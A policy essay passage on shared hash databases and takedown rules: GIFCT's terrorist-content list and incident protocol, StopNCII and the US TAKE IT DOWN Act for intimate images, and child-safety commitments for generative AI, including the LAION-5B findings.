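Later, somebody uploads a copy to a platform run by company B, whose software finds the match in the database. In the procedure described in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the software sends the video to a human reviewer, who confirms the match and applies company B's own rules. Company B might delete the video, or leave it up if it appears in a news report.

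GIFCT emphasises that adding a hash to the database does not itself trigger action on another member's platform. Each member decides how to use the matches, however, and GIFCT does not stop members from blocking them automatically. In an emergency a large platform has little choice but to do so, since Facebook staff, for example, could not have watched 1.2 million uploads in a day before blocking them.

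Members can record whether they agree with a hash that another company has added. By the end of 2025 about 2 per cent of hashes had any such feedback, and nearly all of it was favourable. That could mean the list is accurate, or that companies rarely check one another's work. Checking is also difficult, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. A company can examine an item that another member has listed only when one of its own users uploads a copy.

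At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 were images and 79,000 were videos. Each item had about six hashes on average. Companies use different hashing programs, which produce different codes for the same file, and they separately hash slightly altered copies that count as the same item.

Even 408,000 probably overstates the number of original works. Most of the 800 versions of the Christchurch video came from a single recording, but each looked different enough to count as distinct.

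### From the Buffalo attack to the current procedure

A hash list cannot help detect a live broadcast, because nobody has hashed the video yet. On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the shooting on Twitch. Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). The Christchurch stream had run for about 17 minutes. Twitch achieved this faster response without the database, which became useful only when people who had recorded the stream began posting copies elsewhere.

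GIFCT activated what it then called the Content Incident Protocol, the procedure for footage that an attacker has made. It revised and renamed the procedure in September 2025, but the main steps are these:

1. GIFCT's staff learn of an attack and establish whether the attacker or an accomplice filmed it.
2. The Operating Board formally decides whether to activate the procedure.
3. GIFCT tells its members and the relevant governments that the footage is circulating, and reviews the material.
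4. Members hash the copies they find and add them to the database under a label for that attack.
5. Other members search their own platforms for matches and decide what to do with them.
6. GIFCT briefs members on the attacker and the ideology involved, and holds a debriefing with governments and civil society.

By the end of 2025, 46,280 hashes carried the Buffalo label, but they could not help on a site that failed to act. *The Washington Post* reported that one copy on the video host Streamable drew more than three million views before the site removed it. For the victims, one slow host could undo much of what Twitch had achieved by acting within two minutes.

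The procedure covers only footage made by the perpetrator or an accomplice. This gives some protection to witnesses, whose recordings of the attack are not covered. GIFCT has two other kinds of alert, one for attackers who left a large online trail but no footage, and one for events that are still unclear. Members exchange information about the attack under these alerts but do not add hashes for it.

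Sharing hashes after an attack used to be rare, with 13 cases from 2019 to the end of 2025. GIFCT activated its procedures 14 times in 2025, but only two activations, for a stabbing in Finland and another near Moscow, led to hash sharing. Between 18 September and 21 October 2026, GIFCT announced five cases in its *News & Updates*, in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. More attackers may be filming themselves, or GIFCT may be more willing to act. The 2025 revision also widened the range of harms the framework covers, so the increase is not a reliable measure of terrorism.

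The number of hashes for an attack depends on how many altered copies people made and how many of those the members found and hashed, so it is also a poor measure of how serious the attack was. The largest group, 119,764 hashes, is for the killing of one man in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. Christchurch, where 51 people died, has 90,772.

### What may go on the list

Like NCMEC with PhotoDNA, GIFCT started with the narrowest rule it could easily defend, and listed only groups that the Security Council had already agreed on. It has since widened the rule several times:

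| When | What members could add |
|---|---|
| At first | Images and videos from groups and people on the UN list for Al-Qaeda and ISIS |
| From 2019 | Footage of attacks that the attackers streamed or recorded |
| After a 2021 review | Attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, including PDFs |
| By 2025 | Material that fits a label for a UN-listed group, a type of behaviour or a particular attack |

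About 92 per cent of the hashes now carry a label for a type of behaviour. Among those, the shares are:

| Behaviour | Share of hashes with a behaviour label |
|---|---|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence from terrorist or extremist attacks | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.07% |

Glorification accounts for about 70% of the hashes in the database and leaves more room for judgement than any other category. A reviewer can usually tell whether a video gives instructions for making a bomb, but whether a song, a funeral procession or a montage of old battle footage glorifies terrorism depends on who posted it and why. A hash contains no information about either.

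The changes to the rules are good evidence that the scope has grown, but the 92 per cent figure shows little about how far the content has moved beyond ISIS and Al-Qaeda. A behaviour label describes what an item does, so an ISIS recruitment film can have one too, and GIFCT does not give the share of hashes that concern groups outside the UN list. At least one of the extensions has hardly mattered in practice, since the database contains only about 200 distinct text items.

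GIFCT had good reasons to abandon a rule based only on the UN list. That list covered none of the white supremacists behind attacks like those in Christchurch and Buffalo, so the database would have been aimed almost entirely at Islamist material. Using national lists instead would have created a different problem, because states disagree about who is a terrorist and some call their opponents terrorists. GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project* notes that there is no agreed definition and that relying on government lists alone carries risks. GIFCT now says its criteria cover severe material on which its members broadly agree.

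GIFCT next plans to widen the kinds of information that companies share. In 2025 investigators at member companies told GIFCT that hashes were not enough, and it drafted a non-disclosure agreement that would let them exchange other signals. A working group planned for 2026 was to consider web links, audio and "user journey mapping", which means tracing how people move between services. GIFCT promises safeguards and says it will consult human rights specialists. The hash list protects privacy mainly by containing no information about users, but such information is hard to remove from a record of someone's movement between services, so the specialists will have a harder case to examine.

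### Who belongs and who decides

In 2024 WIRED published an investigation that reported problems at GIFCT. TikTok had applied to join and failed. The magazine raised questions about GIFCT's funding and found that a music video had been added to the hash list by mistake. It also reported that data on how much material members had removed were missing, and that some of GIFCT's advisers felt powerless.

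TikTok's failure to join GIFCT mattered for more than its own users. If terrorist videos move between platforms, a database that leaves out a platform of that size has a large gap. The failure also exposed a weakness of industry consortia. In principle, GIFCT assesses applicants against published criteria, including a public ban on terrorist activity, a way for users to appeal, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. But the board also has to confirm each new member, and its seats then belonged to the founding companies, some of which compete directly with TikTok.

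TikTok, Snap, Roblox, GitHub, SoundCloud, a small platform called 4D Hype, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, joined GIFCT in 2025. X, a founding member under its old name, Twitter, left the same year. GIFCT says X wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 and, according to GIFCT (2026), 44 in November 2026.

The departure of X, a founder, would be stronger evidence that the norm is weak if other companies had followed. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube stayed, and seven companies joined in the same year. Companies' reasons for joining are less clear. GIFCT promises prospective members more credibility with policymakers, which suggests that some join partly to impress potential regulators.

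Not all GIFCT members use the hash database, either. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that have connected to it or are in the process of doing so, and several of these have the same owner. None of the seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025 is on the list. Hashes may be of little use to some members. For example, a company whose chatbot mainly writes text gains more from briefings on how extremists behave than from a list of videos. TikTok's absence is harder to dismiss, because the platform hosts the kind of material that the database covers.

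Funding was the other difficulty. The board has traditionally supplied GIFCT's operating budget, and in 2025 GIFCT made membership dues compulsory to spread the cost. It received about $3.8 million that year and spent $3.2 million, including about $216,000 on incident response and the hash database. The last figure is low because members do the moderation and most of the hashing themselves, but a budget of this size still leaves little for checking the entries that companies add.

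The board has also opened up somewhat, with members electing Discord and Twitch to serve alongside Meta, Microsoft and YouTube for 2026. In November 2026 GIFCT said that opening another elected seat was a priority. If that gives the elected companies three seats, the founders will no longer have a majority, although technology companies will still hold every vote.

Outsiders have only ever had an advisory role. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, a majority of the Independent Advisory Committee came from civil society, and its government members included Australia, Canada, France and New Zealand. The committee's main formal tool was an annual report to the board on priorities and past performance, according to GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026). In one such report, the committee had to ask for early consultation on the dates, location and agenda of a summit. In the annual report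 for 2025, its new chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that the committee unanimously wanted more dynamic and collaborative exchanges with GIFCT and the board. Both requests, though polite, are consistent with what the advisers told WIRED.

On 2 October 2026 GIFCT announced that it would change this arrangement, and on 18 November it introduced a new Independent Advisory Council. GIFCT describes the new model as more flexible, integrated and expertise-driven. Flexibility could help GIFCT consult the right specialist quickly, but it could also let the board choose whom to hear on each question, which would give advisers less power than a standing committee with a fixed membership. The change will resolve the earlier complaints only if the council gets something the committee lacked, such as access to samples of the listed material or a right to a reasoned reply before the board decides.

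### Content cartels and human rights

The best-known criticism of GIFCT came just as it was becoming independent. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warned of a future in which groups of companies decide together what people may say online, without being accountable to anyone. She considers this as problematic as an unaccountable monopoly. More competition, which many critics of the large platforms want, gives users who disagree with a removal no alternative if every platform removes whatever is on the same list.

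Douek does not want companies to stop cooperating. Her essay explores what is useful in collaboration and what might redeem it, and calls for transparency and accountability in decisions that affect a whole industry. A small platform that can't afford specialists in every extremist movement benefits from other companies' expertise through a shared list, but it is also the least able to notice when those experts have made a mistake.

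GIFCT's main answer is that it makes no joint decision about removal, since each member applies its own rules. This answers part of the objection, because a GIFCT member can ignore any hash, whereas a cartel ordinarily binds its members. But companies can reach the same result without an agreement if they all trust the list and few of them check it. The music video that WIRED reported shows the risk. An error by one company's moderator would normally affect only that company's users, but once the hash is in a shared database, it can affect the users of many other services.

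GIFCT also publishes its criteria and annual figures on labels and incidents, which give outsiders far more information than they had in 2017. But the figures describe categories, so someone who suspects that a particular video was listed wrongly still can't find out. Auditing this database faces a weaker legal obstacle than auditing a CSAM list. Researchers and journalists in many countries routinely study terrorist material, so GIFCT could in principle let vetted outsiders compare a sample of entries with the original videos.

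Companies delete removed content once their retention periods end, partly to comply with privacy law. If the hash stays in the database, no one can check whether it was justified, because the only file that could show this is gone. Some members withdraw the hash when they delete the content, but GIFCT describes this as a choice.

In 2021 BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, completed an assessment that GIFCT had commissioned. BSR was concerned, among other things, that the heavy focus on Islamist extremism exposed Muslims and Arabic speakers to more wrongful removals than other users. This was a reason for GIFCT to widen its criteria, since a list limited to Al-Qaeda and ISIS treats similar conduct differently depending on who commits it. But Citron's fear of censorship creep is a reason to keep the list narrow. GIFCT could not fully satisfy both objections, and it chose the broader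 scope.

BSR's recommendations also changed how GIFCT is run. GIFCT adopted a human rights policy, and it requires each member to commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights. It credits BSR's assessment for the decision to add elected companies to its board, though members first filled both seats for 2026, more than four years later. BSR later worked for GIFCT, training its members and reviewing five companies' human rights commitments in 2025. That work has probably made BSR's advice more practical. It also means that no organization without a working relationship with GIFCT has published a comparable review.

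Removing such videos also hinders people who use them to prosecute crimes. Fighters in Syria, Libya and elsewhere have filmed their own atrocities, and investigators have relied on the recordings. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of executions that had appeared on social media. In 2020 Human Rights Watch rechecked the social media posts that its reports had cited as evidence and found that 619 of 5,396, about 11 per cent, had disappeared. It could not always tell whether a platform or the user had removed them, and it did not attribute the losses to GIFCT's database.

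Matching at upload makes this problem worse in one respect, because an investigator can find and save a video that stays online for a week but may never learn of one that a platform blocks immediately. Witnesses and human rights groups who want the world to see such footage are also among those most likely to upload it, and the software can't distinguish them from the terrorist group's supporters.

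Companies could preserve much of this evidence by keeping blocked videos in a secure archive and releasing them to courts and qualified investigators. An archive would be expensive, and it would conflict with the privacy rules that lead companies to delete content. But companies could keep using matching, because the evidence is lost through how they handle content after they remove it.

### How well it works

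GIFCT mostly measures what its members contribute. Its 2025 report counts hashes, activations, events and publications, but not how often uploads matched a hash or what companies did next. Members' own transparency reports don't fill this gap, because GIFCT's criteria require only figures for removals in general. For CSAM, Google's European figures at least show how many matches its reviewers rejected. No comparable figures exist for the terrorist content database as a whole, so outsiders can't estimate its error rate.

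Evidence from individual attacks suggests that matching stops many copies. Facebook's filter blocked four in five of the Christchurch uploads it counted in the first day, and no team of moderators could have kept pace with the rest of the industry's uploads by hand. The added benefit of sharing hashes is less clear, because Facebook could have hashed the video itself and probably would have. The benefit should be larger for a company with a few dozen employees, which might otherwise not know what to look for, but those companies have published the least.

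A better test would compare similar platforms before and after they connect to the database, and count how many people see a video listed in it before the video comes down. Views matter more than removals, as the copy of the Buffalo video on Streamable showed. GIFCT's members have the data to run this test.

Some extremist material still gets through. In 2025, researchers in GIFCT's academic network described extremists' attempts to exploit 18 member companies and reported 48 accounts or pieces of content to members. They looked for examples rather than taking a representative sample, so the small number is not evidence that little material remains.

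Removing extremist material from large platforms also pushes extremists to other services. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman describe how ISIS supporters spread across many newer and smaller services as the largest companies began removing their material. This changes which companies are critical, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. In 2016, a few large platforms accounted for most of the audience, but now one tolerant host can keep a video available for everyone else to link to. GIFCT offers free help to small companies that want to meet its criteria. Three platforms published their first transparency reports in 2025 with that help, but a host that welcomes extremists has no reason to apply.

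## Intimate images shared without consent

Software cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. The same photograph can be sold legitimately on a subscription site and shared abusively on a forum. Campaigners who wanted to use hash matching against non-consensual intimate images (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without consent, therefore had to rely largely on the people in the pictures to identify which images to match. Survivors and lawyers led this campaign. In 2025 it produced a US statute that borrowed wording from the best-known campaign group, although the group opposed one of the statute's two main parts.

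### The campaigners and what they wanted

Holly Jacobs, a survivor of this abuse, founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) in the United States in 2013. That year Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who is now CCRI's president, drafted a model federal statute against it. Citron, who warned of censorship creep in the removal of extremist content, has served as CCRI's vice-president. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), a 2017 CCRI study found that the abuse had affected one in 12 American social media users.

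CCRI tried to persuade legislators and companies at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service, states passed a range of laws over 12 years, and Congress gave victims a right to sue in 2022. Platforms changed their rules earlier, after the long discussions with advocacy groups that Citron reports. CCRI still works with companies. Microsoft belongs to a working group on such images, which CCRI chairs with a domestic-violence network and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

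The charity SWGfL set up the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline in 2015, after Parliament had made it a crime to share intimate images without consent. Its staff advise individual adults and ask platforms to take pictures down. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* records 85,000 reports and more than 450,000 images since 2015, with over 90 per cent of the images removed. About four-fifths of the 24,786 reports in 2025 were chatbot sessions. Women appeared in 98.9 per cent of the images the helpline reported that year. Men mostly sought help because criminal gangs had tricked them into sexual video calls and were demanding money.

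As the helpline learned the limits of removal requests, it demanded more. It asked for a law requiring every platform that accepts uploads to use StopNCII, SWGfL's matching service. It also wanted British internet providers to block pictures that foreign sites refused to remove. SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, described one such case to Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee at its hearing *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024). The helpline had reported 162,000 images that one man had extorted from more than 200 victims. He had gone to prison in 2021, but about 4,000 of the images were still online.

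### How StopNCII works

In 2017 Facebook tested a simple form of matching in Australia. People who feared that someone would post an intimate picture could send it to Facebook, where an employee looked at it and had it hashed. This could block copies, but it asked people who had already lost control of a picture to show it to a stranger at a large company. StopNCII, which SWGfL and Facebook's owner Meta launched in late 2021, removed that step:

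1. An adult opens the StopNCII website on the device that holds the picture. The site asks how old they were in it, and sends anyone who was under 18 to Take It Down, a sister service run by NCMEC.
2. The person selects up to 20 pictures or videos, and the device computes a hash of each.
3. The device sends only the hashes. StopNCII doesn't ask for a name, and issues a case number and a PIN with which the person can follow the case or withdraw it.
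4. StopNCII passes the hashes to its member platforms, which compare them with what users upload.
5. When a picture matches, the platform puts it through its usual moderation, by software or by a person.
6. If the platform confirms that the picture is NCII, it adds a tag to the hash, so other members know that someone has verified it.

Anyone who broke into StopNCII's database would therefore find codes but no photographs. The service keeps IP addresses in its logs for up to 30 days but does not link them to cases. A moderator may see the picture, but only if somebody has tried to post it.

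Because of this privacy, nobody checks the hashes when they arrive. Three people had looked at each image for the first PhotoDNA list, but StopNCII's staff see none, so anyone could submit the hash of an innocent photograph. The design is safe only if platforms check matches before acting on them. When Microsoft extended matching beyond Bing to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams in May 2026, it used only "validated" hashes, according to its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. If that means hashes that a platform has tagged, a wrongly listed picture is unlikely to cause problems on those services, but a genuine intimate image gets no protection there until it has appeared somewhere else.

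StopNCII also requires a copy of the picture, which victims of secret filming often lack. Of the women who contacted the helpline in 2025, 7 per cent said someone had made the images without their knowledge or consent. Videos are harder to protect than photographs because StopNCII gives them ordinary hashes, which no longer match after any edit. A victim can submit an AI-generated fake, but only once it exists, so matching could not have stopped users from making sexualised images with X's chatbot Grok.

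### Who uses it and who stayed out

In November 2025 StopNCII was protecting 2 million images across more than 785,000 cases, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had almost doubled in a year.

How often the hashes stop an image from being shared is less clear. Wright told the committee in November 2024 that people had created over 970,000 hashes and that the system had worked in about 22,000 instances, or roughly two for every hundred hashes. Many people hash a picture because someone is threatening to post it, and some of those who threaten never carry out the threat, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean the system is failing. But pictures may also be circulating on sites that don't use StopNCII, and the figure doesn't separate these cases from unfulfilled threats.

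Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports a much higher number for Bing, with action on 268,899 images by the end of that August. The two counts evidently measure different things. A search engine finds the same picture at many addresses, and Google told the committee that 90 per cent of the intimate images people report to it have duplicates, usually about 30.

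SWGfL's list of members in November 2025 included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky and Bing. It also included OnlyFans, RedGIFs and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. The adult sites matter because general pornography sites made up the largest share of the places where the helpline's clients found their images in 2025, at 26.8 per cent. Adult sites also have a commercial reason to join, since their business depends on showing that the people in their videos consented. Because a charity runs the list, StopNCII has avoided the awkwardness of companies voting on whether a competitor can join, as happened at GIFCT.

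Google was the most important company not using StopNCII's hashes. Sophie Mortimer, the helpline's manager, told MPs that Google handled over 90 per cent of search traffic, and that too many of the helpline's clients had had their pictures shared alongside their full names or where they lived. Google cited policy concerns and the difficulty of making the database work with its systems. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google has since agreed to use the hashes in Search, but the company was not yet on SWGfL's November 2025 list. Neither was Telegram, which accounted for more than 7 per cent of the locations the helpline recorded.

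Pinterest had declined to join StopNCII because it already had filters for sexually explicit pictures. Wright objected that an image can be ruinous without nudity, such as a picture of a woman without the hijab she normally wears. That is true, but StopNCII does not accept such images, so joining would not have helped with them. Pinterest's position is more defensible than he allowed. A site that bans all nudity doesn't need to know whether anyone consented, and a good filter can catch pictures that nobody has hashed. Hash matching would still catch some pictures that the filter misses.

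The engineering work needed to connect is a poor excuse for staying out, since it took OnlyFans only 80 hours. Wright thought the real obstacle was that companies first address harms that regulators oversee, which did not yet include non-consensual intimate images of adults.

### A wider licence for PhotoDNA

In March 2024 Microsoft gave StopNCII an adapted version of PhotoDNA that could run on a victim's own device. On 27 January 2025 the Tech Coalition announced that Microsoft had widened PhotoDNA's general licence, previously limited to CSAM, to cover terrorist content and intimate images of adults.

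With this change, Microsoft openly expanded PhotoDNA's scope. Only a contract had limited the tool to its original purpose, and Microsoft could rewrite that contract. Whether the wider use is harmful depends on who controls each list. StopNCII's hashes come mainly from people asking for protection, so governments have less opportunity to influence its list than a list of extremist videos. That may change slightly, because Meta plans to share hashes of intimate images it has removed from its own apps. Those hashes would help victims who have no copy of the image, but they would also spread Meta's mistakes to other members.

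### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Voluntary matching did not help Elliston Berry, who was 14 when someone made a sexual deepfake of her. Snapchat ignored her complaint and left the deepfake up for nearly a year. Senator Ted Cruz said that she and her mother inspired his bill, according to the Free Speech Center. First lady Melania Trump championed the bill, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act's criminal provisions took effect at once. It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, or to threaten to, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Making a fake and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act. Britain has also made it a crime to create such fakes, with effect from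 February 2026.

The other part gave websites and apps that mainly host users' posts a year to set up a removal process. The person pictured, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the picture, states in good faith that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

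The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rule and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X to comply (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). The FTC began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

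The next day the FTC warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images. The Act does not ban these tools, so the FTC objected that the companies had no removal process. The letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law. In September the agency was still inviting complaints, and it appears not to have sued a platform under the Act by then.

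Federal prosecutors have moved faster on the criminal part. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays another outlet's report of a flurry of cases, some of which it considered questionable.

### False requests and political misuse

Most critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act accept its criminal provisions but object to its removal rule. They compare the rule with US copyright law, which also makes platforms remove material on request. Under copyright law, a user can contest a removal and have the material restored, and someone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. The Act has neither safeguard. Platforms don't have to verify the claim or even the identity of the person making it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

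The Act shields a platform from liability if it mistakenly removes a legitimate image in good faith, such as an adult performer's video reported by a rival. But a platform that wrongly leaves up a genuine victim's picture risks a $53,088 penalty. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a platform that refused a request might need to show the FTC the disputed post in its defence, but privacy law may forbid it to do so. The safest policy for platforms is therefore to remove whatever anyone reports. The EFF, a digital-rights group, expects them to rely on automated filters that often flag lawful material. It also argues that the removal rule covers more kinds of image than the Act's criminal provisions do.

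Some objections concern the people who would enforce the law. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* recalls that Trump told Congress he would use it himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the FTC chairman is enthusiastic about enforcing it with the Department of Homeland Security. The Act does not cover an unflattering picture of a clothed politician, but a platform that removes everything reported to it would remove that picture too.

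CCRI's objection is harder to dismiss because its concern for victims is not in doubt. Tech Policy Press reports that Franks was glad the bill used much of her model statute but called the removal rule a "poison pill". CCRI thought the rule was easy to misuse and likely to backfire on victims. Platforms could receive so many false requests that they miss the genuine ones, and a platform friendly with the administration might ignore both.

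Supporters reply that victims cannot wait. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) describes abusers who use intimate images to coerce and retaliate against their partners, and welcomes a federal duty where platforms were slow and state laws uneven. Meta and Microsoft also backed the bill. NNEDV's points are good arguments for a deadline, but they don't answer CCRI's objection. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline while penalising knowingly false requests and letting users appeal after removal. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish how many requests platforms receive or how many prove false, though these figures would show how serious the problem is.

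### What the law added

| | StopNCII | Removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a platform acts | When someone uploads a match | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| What the victim needs | A copy of the picture | Enough information to locate it |
| What one submission covers | All member platforms | One platform, whether or not it is a StopNCII member |
| Penalty for a platform that does nothing | None | Up to $53,088 per violation |

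The Act mainly added a duty to respond to complaints. Snap had joined StopNCII by March 2024, but membership committed it only to matching hashes, which a company can do well while neglecting complaints. The Act also helps people who have found a picture of themselves but cannot save a copy, and it covers platforms that never joined such a program.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does less to stop an image from spreading than to get posted copies removed. A victim has to find each post and write to each platform, and by then other people may have saved the image. The FTC advises platforms to use hashing to catch reposts, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), but the Act does not require them to check uploads against a shared list of hashes.

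The law may still have promoted matching indirectly. Microsoft expanded its use of StopNCII in the month the removal duty began, mentioning both the Act and Ofcom's plans. Tech.co's *X Absent as Big Tech & Biden Look to End Sexually Violent Imagery* noted that X was absent from a set of voluntary White House pledges on the subject in September 2024, but X was a StopNCII member by November 2025. This fits Wright's view that companies put regulated harms first. However, American and British pressure came at almost the same time, so it is unclear from the dates which mattered more.

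Britain chose to require the matching itself, although in May 2025 the government had rejected almost all of the parliamentary committee's recommendations. The helpline then worked with Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, on amendments to a crime bill, and the government agreed to a version of them by April 2026. According to Mortimer, the resulting Crime and Policing Act requires NCII to be hashed and the hashes to be shared across the industry. Ofcom confirmed its own recommendation of hash matching on 18 May 2026, the day before the American removal duty began, as MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) reports.

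Foreign sites that profit from intimate images shared without consent can ignore American removal requests and British codes alike. The Crime and Policing Act also creates a register of confirmed images and provides for a study of how best to remove them. Internet providers could use such a register to block the images, as they already do with child sexual abuse material, but the Act does not require them to.

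## The child-safety commitments on generative AI

Hash lists, removal requests and blocking registers deal with pictures that already exist, but an AI model can generate new ones in seconds. In April 2024, ten AI companies promised to build and run their models in ways that would prevent people from using them to make CSAM. Two nonprofits organised the pledge: Thorn, which campaigns against child sexual abuse and makes software for detecting it, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology.

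The companies committed to safety by design, building in protection during development instead of reacting to harm after release. Campaigners had approached companies about CSAM, terrorist videos and intimate images only after each was circulating widely. AI-generated CSAM, by contrast, was a small but growing part of the total when the companies signed, according to Thorn (2024). It was still a small share in November 2026, according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026).

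Thorn had reasons to act quickly. With generative AI, one offender can produce abuse images in bulk, turn ordinary photographs of a real child into abuse images, or make new images of a victim whose abuse has already been recorded. Even images of children who do not exist do harm, because police looking for victims have to work out which children are real.

### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

According to Fortune (2023), researchers who study online abuse thought until late 2023 that image models produced child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and innocent photographs of children. Thiel (2023) then showed, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that developers had also trained models on CSAM itself. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied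 the abuse of online services.

The images were in LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, which the nonprofit LAION had published for anyone to use. According to 404 Media, Stability AI funded the development of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model that uses the list.

Most American institutions may not lawfully view CSAM, even to verify it, as a copy of the same article in the AI Incident Database explains. Thiel's team therefore needed a way to find the images without looking at them. It began work in about September 2023, Thiel recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, and proceeded in four steps:

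1. The team picked out links that software had already flagged as probably unsafe.
2. It checked the pictures at those links with PhotoDNA.
3. It searched the dataset for the pictures most similar to those matches, because some of these "nearest neighbours" might be CSAM that no hash list contained.
4. It had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, check the results.

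The team found 3,226 suspected cases, about one for every 1.8 million links, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number is probably higher, since the first step skipped anything the software had not flagged. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that the researchers examined only a small portion of the data AI companies train on.

It is less certain how much these images contributed to what the models can do. Thiel's group thought they probably influenced the models, partly because some victims appeared many times. But a model trained on millions of adult images and millions of photographs of children may be able to produce abuse images without them. The study established that developers had collected illegal material without noticing, but not that removing it would stop a model from producing more.

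LAION took the dataset down at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. These links matched lists from child-protection groups and included the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed (LAION, 2024). The removal could not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. Stability AI replied that it had filtered the data before using it.

Similar mistakes have turned up in software meant to improve safety. Researchers use a dataset called NudeNet to train programs that detect nudity, and in 2025 it was also found to contain abuse images, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*.

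### Who wrote the principles and who signed them

Thorn and All Tech Is Human began work before the Stanford study. In July 2023 they brought together staff from leading AI companies to agree on safeguards, in a group led by Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff. The companies co-authored the resulting paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), and were also its intended audience.

Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed the commitments in April 2024, and Invoke joined in July. Most of these companies develop their own models. Civitai runs a website where people share models that others have built, Invoke provides software for generating images, and Metaphysic makes visual effects for film studios.

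Hugging Face, a major host of AI models, and the developer Inflection helped write the paper but are not on the list of signatories. The image-model developers Midjourney and Black Forest Labs are not on the list either, and neither is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

An earlier version of the safeguards survives in Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST. Thorn wrote it when the paper was nearly finished, and two of the demands later became weaker:

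| | Draft for NIST | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training on adult sexual content alongside images of children | No developer should do it | Developers of open models should make "best efforts" to avoid it |
| After a test has produced abusive content | The next version should no longer be able to produce it | The next version should be less able to produce it |

An open model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer. There are respectable arguments for both changes. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block abusive requests and check the results, while the developer of an open model loses that control on release. Nobody can prove that a model has completely lost an ability. But both changes also reduced what was expected of the companies that were helping to write the text. The shorter principles that the companies signed still call for every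 developer to address the risk of combining the two kinds of image.

### What the companies promised

The principles follow a model through development, deployment and maintenance.

During development, companies are to avoid sources known to contain CSAM, search their training data for it, and remove and report what they find. They are to test whether a model can produce abusive content and retrain it if it can. They are also to mark the images their models generate, so that investigators can tell them from photographs of real children. Some companies do this by attaching a description to the file, which is easy to strip out. An invisible watermark in the picture itself is harder to remove.

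Deployment means releasing the model to users. Companies are to screen what users type and upload, check what the model produces, and give users a way to report abuse. Websites that host other people's models are to assess them first. Thorn's draft for NIST sorted models by how they behave:

| What the model does | What the host should do |
|---|---|
| Cannot generate CSAM | Host it |
| Generates it on request, or by accident | Fix it first, or let people use it only on the host's servers, where filters apply |
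| Someone has adapted it specially to generate CSAM | Refuse it |

Under the maintenance commitments, which apply after deployment, companies are to remove abusive models and "nudify" services from their platforms and search results, keep their safeguards up to date and report CSAM. Thorn keeps a list of hashes of models that people have adapted to generate CSAM, so hosts can recognise those models much as PhotoDNA recognises banned photographs.

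The law already requires some companies to report CSAM. In the United States, companies that provide communication or computing services to others must report it to NCMEC. A developer that provides neither may have no duty to report CSAM it finds in its training data, and Thorn's paper advises such developers to consult lawyers. In Britain, services on which users share content have had to report CSAM to the National Crime Agency since April 2026, according to CameraForensics' *Child online safety legislation* (2026).

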